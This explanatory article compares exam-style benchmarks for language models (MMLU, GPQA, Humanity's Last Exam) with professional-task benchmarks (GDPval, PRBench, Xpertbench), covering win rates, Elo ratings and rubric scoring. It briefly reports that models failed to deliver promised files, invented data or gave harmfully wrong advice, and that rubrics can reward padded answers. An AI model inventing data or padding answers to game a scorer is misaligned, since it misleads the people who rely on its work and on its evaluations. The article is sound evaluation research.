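# Expert-level benchmarks for large language models: how professional tasks differ from general reasoning tests

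## General exams, expert exam questions and professional tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Most of the famous benchmarks resemble school or university exams, but a newer group resembles office work. For these, analysts, lawyers, engineers and scholars take tasks from their own jobs and list what a good result must contain. A person or another model then marks the answers against that list.

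People disagree about what the newer tests add. Some researchers think that exams miss professional work and that it should be measured separately. Others think one general capability explains most scores on most tests, so a good exam already gives nearly all the information. Still others doubt that any set task, however realistic, can represent a job.

### General tests

The best-known exam-style benchmark is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to virology. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

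Scoring such a test takes no judgement. In the original set-up, the model was given a question with four options, often after a few solved examples, and assigned a probability to each of the letters A to D. The letter with the highest probability counted as its answer, and the score was the share of answers that matched the key. Random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, about the expected score for a model that can answer a quarter of the questions and guesses the rest. This is a rough estimate, since a model can also rule out one or two options and guess among the remainder. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to chance.

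Hendrycks and colleagues report a score of 34.5% for workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimate that experts would score 89.8%, where "expert" means somebody who does very well on the exam. For this estimate, they used the 95th-percentile score of test-takers where an exam published one and made an educated guess elsewhere.

Several MMLU subjects have names that are easy to misread, such as "Professional Law", "Professional Medicine" and "Professional Accounting". Here is an accounting item, slightly condensed. An employer withheld $16,000 in tax from an employee's wages during the year. Her tax bill was $16,500, and she paid the difference the following April. How much is subject to the penalty for underpaying estimated tax: $0, $500, $1,650 or $16,500? The answer is $0, because US law waives the penalty when the shortfall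 is under $1,000.

An accountant should know that rule, but the question tests nothing else. Its writer had already found the figures, left out the irrelevant papers and settled what the client needed to know. "Professional" in these subject names is a level of difficulty, the step above "Elementary", "High School" and "College". Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form writing is notoriously hard to score. They also note that legal understanding includes giving answers "with stipulations and explanations", which a single-letter answer cannot include.

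### Expert exam questions

MMLU's questions came from exams that thousands of people pass every year. David Rein and colleagues wanted something harder for GPQA (2023), short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", so specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions for the benchmark. In one, reproduced on the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must choose which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart, from 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The uncertainty principle makes the energy of a short-lived state uncertain, here by somewhat less than a millionth of an electronvolt, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough. Vals AI lets the model reason first and asks it to finish with a set phrase, which a small program looks for in the reply.

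Rein and colleagues checked their claim that the questions were "Google-proof" by testing people on them. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists who held or were pursuing doctorates in the right field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, though they spent over half an hour on average with free use of the web. By the formula above, a person who knew roughly one answer in eight and guessed the rest would score 34%. The gap between the two groups is good evidence that the questions require training and that search is a poor substitute for it.

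Most published scores cover only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the specialist checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three outsiders did. These scores are often confused with results on the full set. For example, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, lists the full-set scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders beside models' Diamond results. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions because the doctoral specialists who checked them had answered them correctly, so a model that scores 80% on Diamond has not outperformed those specialists.

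Humanity's Last Exam, from early 2025, went further in the same direction. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised it and, with its contributors, described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, January 2026). The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize fund helped attract questions, paying $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500.

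About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. The others require a short exact answer. In one, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone embedded in the tissue of a hummingbird's tail muscle. Contributors had to supply a full solution with each question, and the organisers prohibited open-ended questions and questions of interpretation. They also rejected questions that existing models could already answer, and after the release they invited the public to report faulty ones. A language model marks the answers, which takes little judgement beyond recognising equivalent forms, such as a decimal and a fraction for the same number.

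### Professional tasks

*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead drew its tasks from professional work. The team at ByteDance recruited people with at least three years of practical experience in fields such as finance, law, medicine and education. Before writing any tasks, the recruits received training on the difference between "exam questions" and "professional tasks". Each then described a situation from work, gave the background material, specified what the result should look like and supplied a reference answer. The benchmark has 1,346 tasks.

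In one professional task, the model plays a senior analyst at a credit rating agency whose rating committee needs a comparison of two American defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, over 2022 and 2023. The analyst must use the annual reports to work out how new orders in 2023 compared with sales, find each company's most profitable division, and calculate how much of its profit turned into cash. The analyst must also explain why the two companies diverged in a year of rising defence budgets, a question with no single right wording for its answer. The request excludes forecasts and investment advice. The model produces a deliverable, a finished piece of work that somebody could use, which is graded against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria.

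Even so, this request is more helpful than many real ones, because it names the ratios and tells the analyst which parts of the annual report to look in. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) removed much of that help in *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of 130 healthcare and finance tasks. Their tasks start from a brief request, and the model has to work out what the client needs, which documents matter and whether the premise of the request is true. They estimate that a professional would spend 13.6 hours on the average healthcare task and 16.6 on the average finance task, far longer than someone who already knows the answer would spend on a question about hummingbird tendons.

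### Written by an expert, or taken from an expert's work

The title of the *Nature* paper contains the words "expert-level academic questions", and the subtitle of *Xpertbench* is "Expert Level Tasks with Rubrics-Based Evaluation". The term "expert-level" covers two largely unrelated properties, namely whether a specialist wrote the item and whether the item comes from work that specialists do for a living.

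Humanity's Last Exam has the first property but mostly lacks the second. Whoever wrote the hummingbird question plainly knows a great deal about bird anatomy and may have learned the fact through research. But the question tests only the result of that research, not the work involved, such as dissecting the tail, deciding what to count as a separate tendon and persuading colleagues that the count was right.

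A benchmark can also draw all its items from professional work without experts having written any of them. For example, a company could build one from a thousand client requests in its email archive.

Where items come from also affects which ones are selected. The guidelines for Humanity's Last Exam welcomed highly specific knowledge, including trivia and local customs, as long as the answer was beyond dispute. *Xpertbench* selected typical tasks that come up often in a profession over unusual ones. Results on unusual tasks would tell an employer rather little about how a model handles an ordinary week's work, though an obscure fact can still make an excellent exam question.

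The boundary between exam questions and professional tasks is not perfectly sharp. In the rubric for the defence comparison, eight of the twelve criteria each check a single fact or figure, such as Lockheed Martin's ratio of orders to sales, which was about 1.16. Those eight carry 74 of the 105 available points, so most of the marks go to short answers. They differ from exam answers because the model has to find the inputs in two long reports and then build the results into a document, and it can make errors at each step.

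### Saturation, and where the older tests stand

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU reached that point some time ago. The *Nature* paper reports that leading models score above 90%, higher than the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options per question, but Artificial Analysis removed that too when it overhauled its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. VentureBeat reported the overhaul in January 2026.

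GPQA Diamond is an example of a saturated test. On Vals AI's table of 1 September 2026, the top score is 95.45% and the tenth is 93.18%, a difference of four or five questions out of 198. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ties on that table with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is less than a sixth of the price. Yet in the same week Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so GPQA Diamond is not much use for choosing between the two models. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from the index that September. Artificial Analysis added two tests at the same time, including AA-Briefcase, which consists of simulated office projects, several weeks long, built by industry experts.

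Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer, though scores on it have risen steeply. The first three rows below come from the *Nature* paper. The two Claude Mythos Preview rows come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's own testing, and the rest come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, an Anthropic product page.

| Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no tools | 2.7% |
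| o1 | no tools | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | no tools | 25.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | no tools | 56.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | with tools | 64.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | with tools | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | with tools | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | with tools | 74.2% |

The o1 score dates from early 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose from 8% to 74.2% in under two years, but the test conditions also changed. "Tools" here means that the model can search the web, open pages and run code, which added about eight points for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the rise therefore reflects better models, and some of it reflects the use of tools.

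Web access complicates testing further because the questions are public and people discuss them online. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had a second model read the transcripts, and it counted any answer that came from such a site as wrong. The exam's organisers also keep a private set of questions, because a model that does much better on the public ones has probably been trained too closely on them.

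By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to HLE-Diamond, a smaller, refined version of the exam, and listed the original among its legacy tests. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the new version and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Construct validity

Harder questions solve saturation, at least for a while, but they do not improve what psychologists and test designers call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. MMLU's "Professional Law" measures accuracy on bar-exam practice questions very well, but no score on it, high or low, can establish whether it also measures the ability to practise law.

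*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, states that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". The exam covers structured academic problems, not open-ended research. People who quote the score often omit this distinction, and the exam's name adds to the confusion.

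Liu and colleagues kept only professional tasks for which they could define success clearly and mark it objectively, and excluded those that depended on personal preference. This makes the marking fair, but much professional work depends on someone's preference, usually the client's. A benchmark that excludes such work measures only the part of the job on which experts can agree in advance.

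## The case that professional work needs tests of its own

The people who build professional benchmarks mostly accept that exams measure something real, but they object to what exams leave out. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), who introduced *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 finance and law tasks from Scale AI, think exam-style benchmarks measure competence in science and mathematics well but give only a limited view of work that requires specialist knowledge, judgement and a sense of context.

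### What a short answer leaves out

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces the full brief for one task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The model acts as the sound technician of a touring band and must draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram that goes to each venue in advance so that the crew can set up. Two of the five band members sing with in-ear monitors but also like to hear themselves through floor speakers. The drummer sings without in-ear monitors, and the bass player brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The plot must show all this with icons and labels, beside numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

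A drawing can be plainly wrong even though no answer key could list every acceptable one. The brief puts the bass player at stage right and the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. Stage right is the performers' right as they face the audience, so the bass player belongs on the left of the page. A model could define "stage right" correctly in an exam and still draw the band in mirror image. It could also put everything in the right place but make the labels too small to read.

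*Xpertbench* describes real expert problems as "ill-structured", meaning that the expert has to cope with ambiguity, draw on specialist literature and reconcile conflicting requirements. The ByteDance team argues that harder exam questions do not help, because each is still an isolated question with one answer. They extend the criticism to GAIA and BrowseComp, where a model may work through many steps or search the web at length, but the final answer is still a short fact that a program can check. A model therefore gets the same mark whether it weighed its sources carefully or was lucky.

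In law and finance, clients pay partly for the reasoning. Scale AI, in its summary of the PRBench results, reports that models often reached a correct conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning. It considers such answers unusable in a professional setting, where somebody else must be able to follow the logic, yet they would get full marks on a test graded only against an answer key. This mismatch is probably the best single argument for separate tests.

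Akyürek and colleagues also offer weaker evidence, the contrast between fast progress on academic benchmarks and modest returns in business. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), who also want separate tests, note in *GDPval* that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. If AI spreads the same way, returns would be slow at first even if exams measured professional ability perfectly.

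The best model on PRBench, one of the new tests, scored 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law in November 2025. These scores show that the tasks were hard for the models of the time, but not that exam scores were misleading, since an exam can leave out judgement and still rank models in the same order as a test of judgement would. The argument does establish that an employer cannot tell from an exam score alone whether a model's memos are fit to send, so somebody has to read them.

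### How OpenAI chose the work

Adoption rates, GDP growth and the other usual economic indicators lag behind what models can do, so Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval to measure that capability directly and earlier.

The name refers to gross domestic product, and the team chose occupations by their economic weight. They began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, among them finance, government, healthcare and manufacturing. Within each sector they ranked occupations by total wages and took the top five that were "predominantly digital" (one sector supplied only four). To identify these, they took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and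 frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

This gives GDPval grounds to claim that it represents the economy, which Humanity's Last Exam does not claim to do. But the 60% rule admits occupations in which up to 40% of the weighted tasks are not digital, and GDPval leaves out manual and physical work, so a high score for an occupation covers only the part done at a computer.

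The team then recruited professionals with at least four years in the occupation, and 14 on average. Their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Department of Justice. Recruits had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request and the deliverable the professional produced for it. About two-thirds of the tasks come with reference files (one has 38), in formats that include spreadsheets, audio, video and engineering drawings. The professionals matched their requests to O*NET's task lists so that the 30 or so tasks for each occupation would cover a good range of its work. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and five times on average, and the authors revised it between reviews.

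Patwardhan and colleagues say the 1,320 tasks in the full set take an expert 7 hours on average. In their statistics for the full set, they also report a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of 4, so a small number of very long tasks pull up the average. The longest took 605 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. The mean value per task is $391 and the median is $147, calculated by multiplying the hours by the median wage for the occupation.

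### The blind comparison

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and human experts graded the models on those by pairwise comparison. A grader from the task's occupation received the request, the reference files and at least two unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgments per model.

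The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's deliverable to the professional's. OpenAI usually quotes a higher figure that also counts ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, so one model can have two quite different published GDPval scores.

The grading was not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders could therefore sometimes have guessed which model produced a file and favoured the one they preferred. Separately, the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

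### The 2025 results

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, but the reasons for the seven models' losses still show what this kind of test can detect.

Failure to follow instructions was the most common reason that Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok lost. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest failures to follow instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

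More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The team wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert every page to an image and check it before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. A multiple-choice exam would not have revealed the squares, which any client would notice. But the five-point gain also suggests that some of the win rate has little to do with knowledge of law or engineering. A defender of GDPval could fairly reply that professionals are also expected to look at a document before they send it.

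Scores also varied with file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, against 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025). GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Graders praised Claude's layouts, which may explain some of the gap between its scores. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the gap may also partly reflect differences in the work.

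GPT-5's losses also varied in severity. When other experts re-examined the comparisons it had lost, just under half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work. About 29% were bad or catastrophic. In the catastrophic cases, roughly 3%, using the work would have done real harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new expert thought the model's version was better.

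### What a win rate can and cannot show

A 50% win rate is a much better result than 50% accuracy, because two equally good professionals would each win half of their comparisons with each other. If ties count in the model's favour, however, parity is above 50%. When a fraction *t* of comparisons end in a tie, a model as good as the professional wins (1 − *t*)/2 of them and ties *t*, for a total of (1 + *t*)/2. With 20% ties, parity is at 60%. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% includes ties, so it was further from parity than its distance from 50% suggests.

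Because the grader compares whole deliverables, a win rate can reflect anything that an expert notices, including faults that nobody thought to put on a list. It also feeds into a simple estimate of time saved. Suppose that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. Let *H* be the time the task takes the professional, *R* the time to review the model's version, *M* the time the model takes and *w* the win rate. The expected total is

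*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

On the public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues put *H*, the time a professional needs to do the work unaided, at 404 minutes and *R*, the time to review the model's output, at 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes (*M*), and its win rate (*w*) in this analysis was 39%. The total comes to 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work unaided, although the model alone was 90 times as fast. The arrangement saves time only if *w* exceeds (*M* + *R*)/*H*, about 28% here, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. Even a model that won every time would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its output.

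An exam score cannot replace *w* in that formula, because nobody knows in advance how the share of right answers relates to the share of usable memos. The estimate is still rough, because it leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It also treats every losing deliverable as work to be redone, although many were acceptable.

Accuracy has advantages over win rates. A score of 80% on a fixed set of questions means the same thing next year, and anyone can rerun the test cheaply, without hiring an accountant to read for an hour. Presentation doesn't affect the score either. The MMLU question about a tax penalty has one right answer, but a grader comparing two tax memos may prefer the better-looking one even if its figure is wrong. A win rate also doesn't measure absolute quality, since one memo can win even when both are poor.

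Akyürek and colleagues criticize preference rankings from public sites such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote, as coarse, noisy, hard to interpret and lacking expert grounding. GDPval's graders work in the relevant occupation and explain their choices, so the complaint about expertise does not apply. Its verdicts are still coarse, because each one reduces hours of work to a win, a tie or a loss. PRBench instead scores answers against a rubric.

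### Later results and the change of judge

Scores rose quickly. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* confirms that the judges were still human experts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

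A model's win rate against a fixed set of human deliverables cannot exceed 100%, and by April the best models were not far below that. Patwardhan and colleagues had argued that a win rate has no upper limit, because testers can always replace the professional's deliverable with one from a stronger model. Testers can do this, but the win rate would then compare the model with another model instead of a professional.

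By then Artificial Analysis had built GDPval-AA, a version that uses the 220 public tasks but compares models only with each other, without human deliverables. A judge model decides which deliverable is better. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks to Harder Business* reports that GDPval-AA joined the company's Intelligence Index in the overhaul that removed MMLU-Pro. At first Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. A second version, with a new scale, followed on 15 June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, 2.1, draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The models being compared work as agents for up to 250 steps per task, with web search and a computer for running code.

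The result is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. Only differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Version 2.1 corrects for unreliable judging, so the share of wins that the judges actually award will be somewhat closer to half than the formula gives.

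| Date | Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | professionals | 47.6% wins or ties |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | professionals | 70.9% wins or ties |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | professionals | 84.9% wins or ties |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | other models | Elo 1,759.6 (version 2) |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | other models | Elo 1866 (version 2.1) |

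The last two rows use different scales, so the difference between them does not measure progress. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led at 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 25 points either way, so the ratings barely distinguish the three. Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is much more certain and implies it should win about 82% of their comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2, which beat Claude Opus 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, was sixth at 1830, though its margin also overlaps with Claude Opus 5.5's.

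OpenAI itself changed the measures it reports. In July, *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported GDPval-AA ratings instead of the wins or ties against professionals reported on the GPT-5.5 page. In September, *GPT-6 Astra* included neither measure in its table of professional tests. Artificial Analysis still runs GDPval-AA but dropped it from version 5.0 of its index.

The two measures can give very different impressions of how far apart two models are. In comparisons with professionals, GPT-5.5 scored less than 18 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On version 2 of GDPval-AA it was 531 Elo points ahead, which implies that it would win about 95% of their direct comparisons. Differences in judges and set-up may explain some of this, but the results need not conflict, because two models can both beat professionals most of the time even if one nearly always beats the other. The Elo rating is better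 for choosing between two strong models, but it does not show whether either does better work than a professional.

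## How professionals write the tasks and the marking criteria

In GDPval, an expert has to read every deliverable that a model produces. A rubric lets experts do most of their work beforehand, and a judge model can then check any number of answers against it. But a model loses no points for a fault that nobody anticipated, so the quality of the grading depends heavily on who writes the rubric and how. Two large benchmarks, PRBench and Xpertbench, describe their procedures in some detail.

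### Recruiting the writers

Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals for PRBench. All the lawyers held a JD (the American law degree) or a foreign equivalent. For finance, Scale AI accepted a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. The company also checked CVs and set its own qualification test. The finance rule is fairly loose, since a recent master's graduate could meet it without having advised a client.

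ByteDance recruited its task writers through its own Xpert platform, using open registration, referrals and outside vendors. Candidates first sat an exam in their field, then wrote a trial task under the same instructions as the real ones. At least one senior specialist reviewed the trial task and could send it back or reject it. The trial probably matters more than the exam, because a good surgeon doesn't necessarily write good tasks. Those who passed included holders of 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences, as well as many active researchers. About 61% of contributors had ties to leading Chinese universities.

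PRBench's 1,100 tasks average about six per contributor. ByteDance allowed each expert at most three submissions, so the 1,346 tasks in Xpertbench must have come from at least 449 people. The cap limits how much one person's habits can affect the results for a profession.

### Turning work into a task

Scale AI asked its experts for questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that clients had asked them. The instructions discouraged exam-like and theoretical questions, and required tasks to involve substantial analysis, interpretation or creative thinking rather than mechanical problem-solving. Experts wrote 47% of the legal tasks and 26% of the finance tasks from the point of view of a user who, like most clients, lacks expertise.

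In one legal task, a police officer in New Hampshire searched a man's house without a warrant while the man filmed on his phone. The officer arrested him in his own driveway, and a grand jury indicted him for felony wiretapping because the video had sound. His lawyer asks for the best way to defeat the charge before trial.

About 30% of PRBench's tasks are conversations. The expert exchanges up to ten messages with an openly available model, and the model under test writes only the last reply. In a finance example, a bank's treasurer asks how to keep enough liquid assets after a fall in government bond prices, and receives a long general answer. The treasurer then asks which early warnings to set and what exact steps to take, and only the reply to this second question is marked.

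Scale AI encouraged the experts to hint at the relevant country or state, because the right answer to a legal question often depends on it. It also designed the questions so that a model could answer them by reasoning alone, without searching the web, and only a few come with documents. PRBench therefore tests professional advice more than paperwork, and it includes no task like GDPval's stage plot.

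*Xpertbench* also required a reference answer with each task. To write one, experts have to do the task themselves, which helps them notice if the brief leaves out a necessary figure. Reviewers then used the reference answers to decide which tasks they could mark objectively. Akyürek and colleagues describe no such step, and their experts wrote the criteria straight after the question.

ByteDance's tasks are spread unevenly across seven fields. Education has 329, engineering and applied sciences 275, finance 244, law 215, humanities and social sciences 116, computer science 92 and healthcare 75. Education therefore counts more than four times as much as healthcare in an overall average, unless the testers reweight it.

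### Who drafts the criteria

PRBench's experts wrote their own criteria, between 10 and 30 per task, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, confirms that the experts had no help from a model.

ByteDance had Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro draft each rubric from the task and the reference answer. The task's author or another expert then edited and extended the draft. Most of the finished rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria. Chen and colleagues list the benchmark under "human expert construction", which understates the models' role in writing the rubrics.

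Having a model draft the rubrics saves time and makes them more uniform. But people who edit a list tend to correct what is on it and can easily overlook what is missing. A model's draft is most likely to omit what models do not know, and the benchmark is supposed to detect those gaps. The reference answer gives some protection, because an expert wrote it and the draft has to follow it.

The published results give little evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria that suited its own answers. It scored 38.2%, the lowest of the 14 models in the table. Most of the others were newer, so it could still have had a small advantage.

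### The rules for a criterion

Both teams required each criterion to cover a single point and to be plainly true or false of an answer. Akyürek and colleagues added that a criterion must contain everything needed to mark it. "Cites the leading case" would fail, because the marker would have to know which case that is. If the criterion names the case, someone who has never studied law can mark it, and so can a judge model. Akyürek and colleagues also prohibited repetition, so a model does not lose marks twice for one mistake, and asked that the criteria together cover every aspect of a perfect answer.

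The table gives condensed examples from three tasks. The first is the New Hampshire case from PRBench, and the other two are from *Xpertbench*. In one, a Chinese company in Guangxi wants to know whether it has borrowed against its unpaid invoices or sold them, an arrangement called factoring. In the other, the model writes a script in which Confucius and Socrates debate life and death. For each negative criterion, the table shows the range of weights that belongs to its label.

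| Task | Label | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | critically important | cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) as the prevailing law in that federal circuit | +10 |
| New Hampshire | slightly important | suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 |
| New Hampshire | detrimental | mentions *State v. Gerring* | −4 to −7 |
| New Hampshire | critically detrimental | mentions pretrial motions or defences such as suppressing evidence or the right to a speedy trial | −8 to −10 |
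| Guangxi | important | cites Article 761 of China's Civil Code for the definition of factoring | 7 |
| Guangxi | important | does not mistake a pledge of invoices for a transfer | 7 |
| Script | essential | presents Socrates' view that the unexamined life is not worth living, and his way of arguing | 10 |
| Script | optional | works in symbolic images such as the poisoned wine | 2 |

Most of the legal criteria are easy to apply, but some reflect a good deal of opinion. Another defence lawyer might mention a motion to suppress evidence for completeness, particularly since the same rubric gives six points for noticing that the search was probably illegal, but would lose at least eight points for doing so.

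The published rubrics also break their own rules in places. PRBench's treasury task gives ten points for naming all four steps in a set, so an answer that names three gets none. Several criteria in the New Hampshire rubric reward versions of the same argument, that the officer could not reasonably have expected privacy. The script rubric gives ten points if the plot design is, among other things, "clever", and two readers could easily disagree about that. Another of its criteria combines correct format, modern language, the required setting, historical accuracy and balanced dialogue.

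Some tasks are hard to mark against a list of single facts. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial documents, does not split every requirement into single facts, because a complex task could then need more than 1,000 criteria. It allows graded items, such as up to four points for listing four measures of risk. Scripts present a different problem, because their quality depends largely on how well the parts work together, which a list of separate points captures badly.

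### Weights and scores

PRBench's experts first chose one of six labels for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that label's range. The positive ranges are 8 to 10, 4 to 7 and 1 to 3, and the negative ranges mirror them. Choosing the label first makes the numbers more consistent, because people agree more easily that a criterion is essential than that it is worth nine points. ByteDance also combined labels (essential, important and optional) with numbers, but used only positive weights from 1 to 10.

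Let *wᵢ* be the weight of criterion *i*, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The *Xpertbench* score is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

*S* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

PRBench's formula has the same numerator, but only the positive weights go into the denominator:

*s* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ₍wᵢ>0₎ *wᵢ*.

Suppose a rubric has weights of 10, 8, 5, 3 and −6, with the negative weight applied for a fault. The positive weights add up to 26. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but also contains the fault gets 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 points, for a score of 9/26 = 0.35. Without the fault, it would score 15/26 = 0.58.

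Negative weights help discourage padding. If a rubric only adds points, a model can improve its score by mentioning every law that could conceivably apply. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a criterion that penalises an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question.

An answer can score below zero. One that committed the fault in the example and met no other criteria would score −6/26, or −0.23. PRBench includes negative scores when it averages across tasks and replaces the overall average with zero only if it is negative, so a harmful answer can cancel part of the credit for a good one.

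Under both formulas, a memo can get a high score despite an omission that makes it useless. Scale AI defines "critically important" criteria as those without which the answer would fail to address the question adequately. Yet in the example, an answer that misses the ten-point criterion but meets the other three positive ones scores 16/26 = 0.62, higher than the 0.58 for an answer that meets the ten-point criterion and one other.

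Because the Guangxi rubric has no negative weights, it awards points for avoiding mistakes instead of deducting points for making them. It has 13 criteria worth seven points each, and three of them prohibit a mistake. Read literally, the rubric would give a blank page 21 of 91 points, or 23%. An answer that never reaches the difficult issue would get the same 21 points for the mistakes it avoids.

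Akyürek and colleagues also define a second score that removes the difference between the two ways of writing a criterion. Let *P* be the sum of the positive weights and *N* the combined size of the negative ones. The score is

(Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*).

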